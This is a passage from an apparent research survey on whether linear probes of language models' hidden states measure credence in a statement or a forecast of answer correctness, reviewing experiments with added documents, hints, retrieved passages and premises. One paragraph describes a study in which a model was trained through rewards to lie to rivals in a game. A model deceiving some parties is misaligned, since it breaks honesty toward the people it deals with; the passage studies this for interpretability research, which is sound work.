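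If O is the prior odds of the true answer and L is the likelihood ratio in favour of the false one, the forecast falls whenever L is between 1 and O². O² is 19² = 361 for a prior of 0.95, but only 2.25 for a prior of 0.60. With the lower prior, a report with a ratio of 9 would therefore raise both the credence in the false answer (from 0.40 to 0.86) and the forecast (from 0.60 to 0.86). The best test therefore uses facts that the model knows well and sources that are convincing but not overwhelming. The upper limit on L would not apply to a forecaster who knew the official answers, who would put the model's chance of being right near 0 as soon as the model switched to "Sydney".

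The test can also be reversed by using a true document to correct the model's mistake. The credence in the mistaken answer should then fall while the forecast rises. Researchers would need to find many confident mistakes to run this version, whereas they can write false documents about any well-known fact.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead when two candidates for what it measures agree on all its training data. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the answer the game prescribes, because the two are always the same there. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite. Jayabahu tested such probes on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals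 every time. At the last layer, their average AUROC for the truth was 0.006, far worse than chance. Since reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, the same probes scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

Probes that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth. They also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The result still shows that the hidden states already contained the information and the first probes misread it. A correctness probe trained without documents has a similar problem, because in its training data the model's credence in an answer usually agrees with the answer's correctness.

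Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases in mathematics and factual recall where a model's own judgement of an answer disagreed with the facts. When the two strongly conflicted, directions derived from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. A probe's training label therefore doesn't determine which row of the table it belongs in. A probe trained to forecast accuracy could respond to a credible but false document much as a credence would.

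### Holding the statement fixed

These predictions all concern a credence in one statement, so measuring the model's confidence in its latest answer can mislead. In the example with a likelihood ratio of 99, the credence in "Canberra" would fall from 0.95 to 0.16, but the readings would fall only from 0.95 to 0.84 because the second would be for "Sydney".

Averaging over many questions makes this worse, because the average mixes answers the model kept with answers it changed. Researchers can fix the problem by placing the same statement, word for word, after each document and reading the hidden state at the same token of that statement. For a correctness probe, they can instead make the model process its original answer after the document, even if it would no longer give that answer.

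Many existing designs don't track confidence in one fixed statement. Tran averages the hidden states over the tokens of whatever answer the model gives at each turn of a conversation, so when the answer changes, the reading is about a new statement. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the hidden state before the model has produced any answer. That reading can forecast whether the coming answer will be right, but it isn't about a particular statement. It also correlated strongly with whether the models replied "I don't know", which we would expect whether it forecasts correctness or measures how settled the answer is.

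### Controls for a frozen probe

A frozen probe may misread the hidden states that longer prompts produce. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how context changes a model's "truth vector". This vector is the difference between the model's hidden states when it is about to give a true answer about a statement and when it is about to give a false one about the same statement. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the truth vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles in the early layers. Their directions became more similar in the middle layers but never matched exactly.

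Suppose a frozen probe's weights point along the old truth vector, and a document turns the vector by an angle θ without changing its length. The gap between the probe's log odds for true and false answers is multiplied by cos θ, so a turn of 60 degrees halves it. The probe would show less confidence even though the model may separate true from false as well as before. Adarsh and colleagues also found that context usually lengthened the truth vector, which could push a probe's readings towards 0 and 1 and look like extra confidence.

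Length-matched filler shows how much of a shift comes from adding text. Adarsh and colleagues matched their contexts in length with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense and random Wikipedia paragraphs, and also tried contexts that belonged to other statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, documents that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the last layer's truth vector 13 to 22 degrees further than the fillers did. For legal bills, however, filler turned it at least as far as the relevant text did. Fluent filler is the fairer comparison, since random characters differ from a real document in more than relevance. Filler that mentions Canberra's lake but not the city's status would also help control for shared words.

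A document might also push every reading in the same direction. Comparing the readings for a statement and its negation can reveal this, because credence in one should fall as credence in the other rises. Schouten and colleagues combine the reading for the statement, p⁺, with the reading for its negation, p⁻, as ½(1 − p⁻ + p⁺). If a document raises p⁺ from 0.6 to 0.8 and p⁻ from 0.4 to 0.6, the combined reading stays at 0.6.

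Testing a probe on held-out questions, which it never saw in training, can reverse a result. Tran studied wrong answers that a model kept when asked again. When probes were scored on their own training questions, the average reading for these answers rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. On held-out trivia questions, it still clearly rose for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. One likely reason is that a probe overfits its training questions. It gives the wrong answers among them readings near 0, so almost any change in the hidden state raises those readings.

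To make a shuffled-label probe, a researcher randomly reassigns the labels "right" and "wrong", then trains the same kind of probe on the same hidden states. This probe has learned nothing about correctness, so any shift in its reading comes from the change in the hidden states and the fitting procedure. Tran trained 100 shuffled-label probes for each comparison. On Qwen2.5-7B, their shifts stayed near 0, while the real probe's reading rose by 0.38. On Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and one of the tests with Qwen2.5-14B, between 29% and 59% of the shuffled-label probes matched the real probe's shift.

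A text-only baseline predicts the same thing as the probe without using hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses a classifier with eleven features of a model's written reasoning, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model backtracks. For a document test, the features could include the document's length, its negations and the words it shares with the statement. If these features predict the probe's shifts well, a surface cue may explain the shifts. The baseline has to be simple, because a powerful text classifier could identify which documents support the statement, and its success would then not be evidence that surface cues explain the shifts.

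## Experiments that add a document or hint answering the question

The test goes back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues added documents and hints to questions and measured the effect on P(IK), an estimate of the probability that a model knows the answer. They attached an extra output to the model and read the score from it at the last token of the prompt. To make the training data, they had a model answer each question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the ideal score for that question was about 0.67.

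This training also changed the model's own weights, so P(IK) is not a probe on an untouched model. If the score responds to a document, that is evidence that a model can learn to estimate its chance of success from the prompt, but its original hidden states may not have contained such an estimate. The training questions came without documents, so in that respect the design is as strict as one with a frozen probe.

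### Articles for trivia questions

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had a P(IK) of only 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame above the question raised the score to 78%. Both numbers estimate the chance that the model's answer will be right, whatever that answer is, and neither is a credence that the answer is Idaho. So although the odds increased by a factor of about 16, that factor isn't the article's likelihood ratio.

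Kadavath and colleagues then compared P(IK) with and without Wikipedia articles for questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions paired with relevant articles. The articles raised the average P(IK), and shorter ones raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

The effect of length fits a forecast of success slightly better than a credence. Two articles that state the answer equally plainly are about equally good evidence, whatever their length, but a model is more likely to miss the answer in the longer one. This support for the forecast is weak, because a model that misses the answer has no new evidence, so its credence would also rise less on average. The researchers also cut the longest articles off at 7,000 tokens, which may have removed some answers.

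P(IK) may also measure how easy a prompt is for models in general, since an article containing the answer would help almost any of them. To check how much of the score was specific to one model, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, then compared the scores on questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only model A got right. The scores therefore contain some information about the particular model, but these differences of 5 and 7 points are small next to the 60-point rise on the rodeo question.

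### Hints for mathematics problems

The hints were for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. P(IK) was not trained on these problems. In one problem, four pupils collect points towards a class trip, and the hint calculates each pupil's total and then gives the final answer. Kadavath and colleagues cut the hints off at different points, and P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the hint. The rise was more consistent when P(IK) had been trained on four kinds of task instead of trivia alone.

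The experiment also compared correct hints with wrong and unrelated ones. The wrong hints were solutions written by the 52-billion-parameter model that reached a wrong answer, and the unrelated hints were hints to other problems. Correct hints produced the highest scores. Wrong hints produced lower scores but still partly fooled the models, and unrelated hints reduced the score.

The wrong hints are the closest match to credible but false documents, which would distinguish a credence from a forecast of the model's own success. But the model already failed most of these problems without help, so a forecast could not fall much. The score also came before the model answered, so it didn't measure confidence in the hint's answer or in any other fixed statement. If P(IK) rose somewhat after a wrong hint, that could mean that the model found the wrong solution convincing, that it couldn't spot the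 mistake when forecasting its success, or that the score rises whenever the prompt contains worked arithmetic.

### Whether unrelated text should lower the score

An unrelated hint has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave a credence unchanged. But a forecast of success should fall if the hint makes the model more likely to fail. Whether the drop in P(IK) was an error therefore depends on how much unrelated hints reduce the model's accuracy.

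This can vary greatly between two versions of the same model. Yeh and Li (2026) found this in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* when they compared the base version of Gemma3-27B, which has only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. The table gives their results for trivia questions that the model could answer without any document.

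| Document in the prompt | Base model: correct | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| On a similar topic but unhelpful | 79.5% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

When the document is random, the instruction-tuned model mostly stops answering, so a good forecast of whether it will answer correctly should drop almost to zero. But the model presumably hasn't come to doubt that Paris is the capital of France because it read about something else. The output of a correctness probe that reads the hidden state before the answer could therefore fall sharply, and be an accurate forecast, without any loss of credence.

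Kadavath and colleagues' models were closer to the base version, since their only instruction tuning was the P(IK) training. The base model's 89.4% suggests that random text alone should lower a good forecast only a little. However, a hint to another mathematics problem is more like the unhelpful document on a similar topic, because the model could confuse its numbers with those in the question. So some of the fall in P(IK) probably reflected a correct forecast that the hint would distract the model. Whether the whole fall was justified depends on how often the same models failed when given the same hints.

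Unrelated documents also create a problem for frozen probes. Yeh and Li compared hidden states at the last prompt token and found that, in instruction-tuned models, random documents often changed them more than relevant ones did. The model declined to answer more often when the change was larger. This effect largely disappeared in the base models.

If a frozen probe's reading is a credence, adding an unrelated document to the prompt should barely change its log odds, even when the hidden state changes a lot. The shift in log odds is w·(h₂ − h₁), where w is the probe's weight vector and h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states without and with the document. For this to be near zero when the hidden state changes a lot, the change must be almost entirely orthogonal to w, which is a demanding requirement for a probe trained only on prompts without documents. A relevant document can change the hidden state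 much less and still move the reading, as long as the change is along w.

### A context experiment on an untouched model

Kossen and colleagues added documents to the prompt without changing the model's weights. They had trained their semantic entropy probe, which estimates how likely a model's answers are to vary a lot in meaning, only on questions without documents, and they did not retrain it.

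One experiment added the accompanying passages to trivia questions, which were normally asked without them because the passages made the answers too easy to find. With the passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the measured semantic entropy of its answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Six equally common answers would give an entropy of about 1.8, and two would give about 0.7, so the model went from giving many different answers to mostly repeating one. The probe's estimates, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passages, shifted downwards.

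This is better evidence about a model's original hidden states than the P(IK) results, because Llama-2-7B had no training in judging its own knowledge. Its hidden states still changed with the passage in a way that a linear probe could detect. Kossen and colleagues ran the experiment to check that their probe wasn't relying on an accidental feature of the questions.

The rise in probed confidence is harder to interpret, because the probe read the hidden state at the end of whichever answer the model gave. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78% with the passage, so the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one on at least 52% of the questions. For most questions, the readings before and after the passage were therefore for different answers, and they don't show how the model's credence in its first answer changed.

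A false passage could have the same effect, because semantic entropy is 0 whether the model keeps repeating a right answer or a wrong one. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give the same reading in both cases.

### Why helpful documents can't settle the matter

The results for P(IK) and the semantic entropy probe rule out the hypothesis that the reading depends only on the question. They are compatible with most of the rival hypotheses, because a passage that contains the right answer should raise a credence in that answer, a forecast of success and a measure of how settled the answer is. It would also raise the reading of a probe that detected words from the answer in the prompt. That last possibility deserves attention because the presence of the answer strongly affects how models respond. Tran found that a single retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent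 errors if it contained the answer, and at most 16% if it didn't.

Neither study included false documents from credible sources. Adding them would be simple for trivia questions, since a researcher can change only the name in a passage. The researcher could then apply the probe to the same statement after the true passage, after the altered passage and with no passage at all. Kossen and colleagues didn't need this comparison because they were testing whether their probe tracked semantic entropy, which they had measured directly.

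### Probes and retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and adds them to a model's prompt before the model answers. RAG has made the model's confidence after reading a document a practical problem, because search systems often return documents that don't help.

The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are a close counterpart to P(IK) on unmodified models, but they read questions without documents. Jin and Lu (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*, added the documents. They trained a classifier on hidden states from a model's middle layer, just before its first answer token, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They then applied the classifier to the same questions with different passages in the prompt and calculated the shift

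confidence with the passage − confidence without it.

For each question, Jin and Lu treated the five passages that most increased the model's confidence as helpful and the five that most decreased it as harmful. They used these labels to train a reranker, a separate model that sorts retrieved passages so that the best ones reach the language model. They report a 5.19% improvement in passage selection and a 4.70% improvement in the accuracy of final answers.

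The shifts must therefore contain useful information about the passages. They also went in both directions for the same question, so the classifier was probably not responding only to the presence of extra text. But we would also expect better accuracy if the classifier forecasts success, and the labels would be wrong in exactly the cases that would distinguish a forecast from a credence. A convincing false passage would count as helpful if it raised the reading, and a true passage would count as harmful if it made the model doubt a mistaken answer without persuading it to switch to the right one.

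Jin and Lu also used the reading to decide whether to search. If the model's confidence on a question was above a threshold, they skipped the search and let it answer directly, which cut retrieval costs by 7.1%. The risk is that a confidently wrong model never receives the document that would correct it.

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 models using prompts that already contained five documents along with a question. In one version, one document contained the answer; in another, none did; and in the third, two gave conflicting answers. They replaced the names in the documents with made-up ones so that the models couldn't use stored knowledge. A logistic regression probe on the last token of the prompt identified the version with up to 91% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier based on word frequencies reached only 36%,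 so the probes weren't relying on simple differences in vocabulary.

These probes classify the evidence rather than measure confidence in an answer, and they aren't frozen. Their success shows that the hidden states contain information a credence would need, including whether the sources disagree. When Huq and colleagues instructed Qwen3.5-9B to decline or to point out conflicts where appropriate, it did no better than chance, although a probe on the same model was 91% accurate. Evidently a model's hidden states can represent the state of the evidence without its responses reflecting it. A confidence probe trained on bare questions could miss this information too, which suggests caution about negative results from frozen probes. But because the names were made up, the models had no prior information about the answers, so the experiment can't show how they weigh a document against what they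 learned in training.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) uses hidden states to estimate how uncertain a model's answer is when the question comes with a text. It combines three features meant to capture how far the model relies on the text, how well it understands the text and how honest it is. The method needs only a few labelled examples and did better than popular alternatives. Separating reliance from comprehension could help explain why a frozen probe fails to respond to a document, since a model might have understood the document but not relied on it. However, the combined score estimates uncertainty about whatever answer the model gives.

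### Five axioms for uncertainty after retrieval

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) gives five axioms for how a measure of uncertainty should change when a document is added to the prompt. The axioms assume that the document is accurate and doesn't contradict itself.

| Axiom | The model's answer | The document | Uncertainty should | Did the methods comply? |
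|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays the same | Supports it | Fall | Mostly |
| 2 | Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise | Mostly not |
| 3 | Changes | Contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall | Mostly |
| 4 | Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise | Mostly not |
| 5 | Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same | Partly |

Axioms 1, 2 and 5 also apply to credences, because they keep the answer fixed. Axiom 3 doesn't, because it compares confidence in two different answers. A model that follows Bayes' rule can break axiom 3 by being less certain of its new answer than it was of the old one, as in the Canberra example, where confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.84.

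Soudani and colleagues tested seven methods on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, and none satisfied all the axioms. Four of the methods compute entropy from the probabilities of sampled answers, and the other three measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

The failures on axiom 2 are the most relevant to credences. On questions from PopQA, a set that covers obscure subjects as well as famous ones, the researchers added documents from a keyword search. When Llama2-chat kept a right answer, its semantic entropy fell from 3.78 to 3.21. When it kept a wrong answer, the entropy should have risen but fell from 4.16 to 3.55, a slightly larger drop. (These figures come from a different formula from the one Kossen and colleagues used, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

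This result may overstate the failure to distinguish support from contradiction. The test counted every wrong answer as one that the document contradicted, but a keyword search may well return a document that doesn't mention the answer. With documents chosen to contain the right answer, semantic entropy fell by 1.57 when the model kept a right answer and by only 0.28 when it kept a wrong one, and the second change wasn't statistically significant. Semantic entropy therefore distinguished the two cases, though it still didn't rise after a contradiction. When Soudani and colleagues repeated the analysis using a classifier to label whether each document contradicted the answer, axioms 2 and 4 failed again.

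The results for unrelated documents show that an overall average can mislead. Across all the PopQA questions, adding an irrelevant document reduced Llama2-chat's average semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37, which suggests that irrelevant text makes the model more confident. But on the questions where its answer stayed the same, the average rose from 3.90 to 4.32, which suggests that the model became less confident. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the questions on which the model kept its answer had lower entropy to begin with.

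*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval-augmented models, also includes a database of irrelevant documents. It separates questions the model already knows the answer to from those it doesn't. The same separation would be useful in a probe experiment because unrelated text can affect the two groups differently. *URAG* turns open questions into multiple-choice ones and measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. A larger set means the model is more uncertain.

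Soudani and colleagues improved the existing scores by adjusting them according to whether the model's answer followed from the document. The best version, which used a separate fact-checking model to judge this, raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA from 0.64 to 0.72. The original scores evidently missed some of the document's information about the answer.

Neither the seven methods nor conformal prediction uses a probe, so these results don't show directly whether a probe reading would pass. They are relevant to probes trained to predict semantic entropy. The more accurate such a probe is, the more closely its readings should follow semantic entropy when a document contradicts the model's answer, including when the entropy falls instead of rising. A probe trained to predict correctness instead could do better on axiom 2, particularly if it is applied again to the model's original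 answer after the document is added.

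## Experiments that put supporting, contradicting or unrelated sentences before a statement

In most of the experiments with documents and hints, the model's answer could change along with the evidence. Schouten and colleagues instead kept a statement fixed, varied the sentences before it and took the probe reading at the same place each time, to test whether truth probes take account of the surrounding text and do so consistently. Their experiment probably comes closest to directly testing whether a probe reading behaves like a credence.

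### Statements and premises

Schouten and colleagues used two datasets. One of them, EntailmentBank, pairs school science questions with facts that lead to the right answer, which they call premises. For a question about whether the main function of a tree's trunk is to provide air or support, the statement under test is that "support" is the correct answer. For other questions, the statement is that a wrong answer is correct, so the premises contradict it. The table shows their five conditions for the trunk question.

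| Condition | Example of a sentence before the statement | What a credence in "support" should do |
|---|---|---|
| No premise | None | (Baseline) |
| Affirmed | "A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree" is correct | Rise |
| Negated | The same sentence, ending in "incorrect" | Fall or stay the same |
| Unrelated | "Role means function" is correct | Stay the same |
| Scrambled | "Y iguwd my u eekb wi p owwr zen ntxrmvckwn krh sdrf" is correct | Stay the same |

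The other dataset, SNLI, is about pictures that are not shown to the model. In one prompt, the premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes picture A, and the statement is that the children are wet. An unrelated premise comes from a different item and describes picture B. A model may have learned about tree trunks in training, but the prompt is its only source of information about these pictures.

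Schouten and colleagues tested Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, and OLMo-7b with and without instruction tuning. They trained one set of probes on statements without premises and another on statements with affirmed premises. The first set are frozen probes, because they were applied to statements with premises only during testing. Both sets included logistic regression, mass-mean probes, contrast-consistent search, and a new method that needs no labels, like contrast-consistent search, but converges more reliably. Each statement ends in "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the hidden state at the full stop that follows. A statement's score combines the readings for both endings.

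### Four error scores

The premise effect is the change that an affirmed premise produces:

premise effect = p(affirmed) − p(none),

where p(affirmed) is the reading for the statement after the affirmed premise and p(none) is the reading for the statement alone. It should be positive if the premise supports the statement and negative if the premise contradicts it. Some probes' readings move more than others overall, so Schouten and colleagues express their error scores as multiples of this effect.

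| Score | Definition | What a score of 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Size of p(scrambled) − p(none), divided by the size of the premise effect | Gibberish does not move the reading |
| E2 | Size of p(unrelated) − p(none), divided by the size of the premise effect | An unrelated premise does not move the reading |
| E3 | [p(negated) − p(none)] / premise effect, or 0 if this is negative | Negating the premise never moves the reading the same way as affirming it |
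| E4 | Size of p(negated) − p(affirmed), divided by the size of the premise effect | It makes no difference whether the prompt affirms or negates the premise |

The E3 and E4 scores correspond to two ways a model can treat a premise. If a model accepts everything the prompt asserts, it should not become more confident in a statement when the prompt rejects a fact that supports it, so its E3 should be 0. If a model evaluates each premise independently of the prompt, its confidence should not depend on whether the prompt calls the premise correct, so its E4 should be 0. Schouten and colleagues regard both approaches as legitimate and don't expect a model to have low scores on both.

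E3 matters more for a credence, because Bayes' rule doesn't let a credence in a premise rise both when a source affirms the premise and when the source rejects it. Breaking this rule is partly excusable in a model. A prompt that says it is incorrect that trunks support trees still mentions the idea, and the reminder may raise the confidence of a model that already represents the idea as true.

A high E4 is not necessarily an error. If an affirmed premise raises a credence from 0.5 to 0.8 and a negated one lowers it to 0.3, then E3 is 0 and E4 is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. A Bayesian who treated the prompt as fairly reliable testimony could easily get these scores.

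### Results on the science questions

The next table gives the average readings and error scores for Llama2-7b on EntailmentBank, using the layer where each probe was most accurate. Without a premise, the average reading was 0.49 or 0.50 in every row. The last row compares the model's own output probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word, without using a probe.

| Source of the reading | Supporting premise: affirmed | Supporting premise: negated | Contradicting premise: affirmed | Contradicting premise: negated | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
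|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Mass-mean, trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Mass-mean, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
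| The model's own output | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |

The frozen logistic regression probe's average output rose from 0.50 to 0.78 after a supporting premise and fell from 0.50 to 0.24 after a contradicting one, though its training data contained no premises. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises. They take this as a sign that the models don't store what they believed before reading the premises separately from what they believe afterwards.

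The size of these shifts is less certain. The 0.50 appears to be a single average over both groups of statements, and the supported statements are the ones that give right answers. A working truth probe should score those above 0.50 even without premises. If it averaged 0.60 on them, for instance, the premises would have added only 0.18.

Comparing affirmed premises with negated ones avoids this problem. The frozen probe's average for supported statements was 0.78 when the prompt marked the premises as correct and 0.59 when it marked them as incorrect. For contradicted statements, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the premises end in "correct" or "incorrect", so neither a fixed predictor nor a probe that counts shared words could produce these gaps. Shared words are a concern in this dataset because the premises often contain the right answer,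 as "supporting" does in the example. The word "correct" raised the readings for supported statements and lowered them for contradicted ones, so the probe was not simply reacting to that word.

Some probes did less well. When trained without premises, the new method that needs no labels averaged only 0.55 after supporting premises and 0.45 after contradicting ones at its most accurate layer. Llama2-7b's hidden states evidently responded to the premises in ways that this probe mostly failed to detect.

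### Averages over statements

The table's first row can be used to calculate E3 and E4, but the results don't match the published scores. For supported statements, the premise effect is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28. This gives

E3 = (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.28 ≈ 0.32 and E4 = (0.78 − 0.59) / 0.28 ≈ 0.68,

whereas the published scores are 0.21 and 1.36.

One reason is that Schouten and colleagues calculate each score for each statement separately, then average the scores after dropping the most extreme ones. An average of ratios generally differs from a ratio of averages.

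| Statement | No premise | Affirmed | Negated | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Average of the scores | | | | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| Scores from the average readings | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Statement B raises the average E4 because its premise effect is only 0.10, and dividing by such a small number makes an ordinary difference look large. The average readings also don't show that negating the premise raised the reading for A and lowered it for B.

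The other reason is the shared baseline. If the supported statements averaged 0.60 without premises, E3 would be 0 and E4 would be 0.19/0.18, or about 1.06, which is closer to the published figures. The published E3 of 0.21 is therefore better evidence than the averages. It suggests that rejecting a premise usually didn't move the reading in the same direction as affirming it, or did so only weakly.

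### Shifts after irrelevant text

The frozen logistic regression probe had an E1 of 1.04 and an E2 of 0.90. Relative to each statement's premise effect, gibberish and unrelated facts moved the probe's reading about as much as relevant facts did, whereas a credence should respond more to relevant facts. A researcher who saw the reading for one statement shift after one document therefore couldn't tell whether the document's content caused the shift.

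These scores don't measure the direction of the shifts. Gibberish might raise the reading for half the statements and lower it for the rest, leaving the average at 0.50. Relevant premises, by contrast, moved the averages consistently. The published tables give average readings only for statements with no premise, an affirmed premise or a negated premise, so they don't show whether irrelevant text also pushes readings in one direction.

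Small shifts from relevant premises can also inflate E1 and E2. Suppose gibberish shifts the readings for two statements by 0.08 each, and relevant premises shift them by 0.40 and 0.05. The ratios of gibberish to relevant shifts are 0.2 and 1.6, which average 0.9, even though the relevant premises shifted the readings almost three times as much overall. Leaving out extreme scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Dividing the average size of the irrelevant shifts by the average size of the relevant ones would give a more reliable comparison.

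The unrelated premises for the science questions weren't always irrelevant either. They came from a list of facts that looked useful but that the dataset's annotators hadn't chosen for the explanation. For example, one question is about why visibility is poor in heavy fog, and one of its "unrelated" premises is "Clouds / dusts block visible light", which could reasonably change someone's confidence in an answer. But gibberish, which gives no reason to change confidence, had a slightly larger effect.

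Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to the models. They acknowledge that either the probes or the models could be at fault. A frozen probe might be inaccurate on hidden states unlike those in its training data, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's own output did about as badly, with an E1 of 0.96 and an E2 of 0.90. The larger model, Llama2-13b, did no better, with an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45 for the frozen logistic regression probe.

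Training with premises halved the E1 of logistic regression on Llama2-7b, from 1.04 to 0.52, and reduced its E2 from 0.90 to 0.58. Either score can fall because irrelevant text shifts the probe's reading less or because relevant text shifts it more. Judging by the average readings for supported statements, the premise effect grew from 0.28 to 0.42. That growth alone would have lowered E1 to about 0.69 and E2 to about 0.60. So the probe probably did become less sensitive to gibberish, but almost all of the improvement on unrelated facts may come from a stronger response to relevant text.

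These retrained probes are weaker evidence about credences than the frozen ones, since they could have learned to detect agreement between the premises and the statement. The two kinds of training also produced different, though possibly related, directions, so a frozen probe may miss part of how a model represents a statement's truth in context.

### Statements about unseen pictures

The results were weaker on SNLI. At its most accurate layer in Llama2-7b, the frozen logistic regression probe averaged 0.67 for supported statements when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.75 when the prompt called it incorrect. For contradicted statements, the averages were 0.32 and 0.24. Calling the premise incorrect therefore moved the probe's output further in the same direction than calling it correct did. At a later layer, where the probe's errors were smallest, the averages were in the right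 order (0.65 and 0.57 for supported statements), but accuracy was 75% instead of 85%.

Part of the trouble is a known flaw in SNLI. The wording of a statement often shows whether the premise supports or contradicts it, so a probe can learn the pattern without any premises. Schouten and colleagues suspect that logistic regression learned this pattern. A probe that relied on it would still separate supported statements from contradicted ones when the prompt rejected the premise, because their wording wouldn't change.

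The probes trained with premises moved much further, but they also responded oddly to negation. Logistic regression averaged 0.93 for supported statements after an affirmed premise and 0.77 after a negated one, with an E3 of 0.63. On the science questions, a rise after a negated premise could be explained by the model knowing that the premise was true, but that can't explain a rise here, because the premise is about a picture the model has never seen.

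Another possible justification is that a description can be incorrect because of a detail, such as the number of children, as Schouten and colleagues point out. Someone who rejects "Four children are playing in some water" might be looking at three children in a pool. Nothing before the premise suggested a picture of water, so even a rejected description could reasonably make it more likely that the children are wet. To remove this ambiguity, the prompt would have to specify what was wrong with the description.

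Despite these problems, the probes learned more than a pattern in the statements, because the readings of both logistic regression and the mass-mean probe changed with the premises. But for frozen logistic regression, E1 was 0.91 and E2 was 1.13, so irrelevant text again had about as much effect as relevant text. These unrelated premises really were irrelevant, because they described a different picture.

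Instruction tuning changed how the probes responded to negated premises. Schouten and colleagues compared E3 with E4 in the two versions of OLMo-7b, using frozen probes and the science questions. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned version, the balance shifted towards E4, so the readings depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat what the prompt asserts as true. The shift could reflect a credence that gives more weight to what the user says, or a record of what is true according to the text. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it includes no unreliable source or work of fiction.

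### Changing the representation of a premise

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions the probes read. They shifted Llama2-13b's hidden states for an affirmed premise backwards along a probe's direction in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. This should make the model represent the premise as less true without changing the prompt. They then measured the probe reading for the statement that followed.

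The readings fell by at most about ten percentage points for supported statements and rose for contradicted ones. Because the researchers altered only the premise, the model's processing must have carried the change to the statement. A probe direction that merely happened to correlate with truth wouldn't be expected to have this effect, so the result goes some way towards meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

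Changing the text had a larger effect. When the prompt called the supporting premises incorrect, Llama2-13b's mass-mean probe, trained with premises, averaged 0.58 instead of 0.86. A drop of ten points is a little over a third of that difference, so the model probably also represents the rejection of a premise in ways that this direction doesn't capture. Logistic regression was usually the most accurate probe but had a smaller effect than the mass-mean probe or the new method, so the most accurate probe doesn't necessarily find what the model uses.

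The experiment compared three learned directions with one another but not with random directions, which would have shown how much any disturbance of the same size changes later readings. It also measured the effect only on the probe's reading for the next statement, not on the model's answers.

### Why unrelated text moves the reading

One possible reason is that the truth vector turns, as Adarsh and colleagues measured, and this could make a frozen probe inaccurate. Two other explanations concern the model itself and would apply to its output as well as to a probe.

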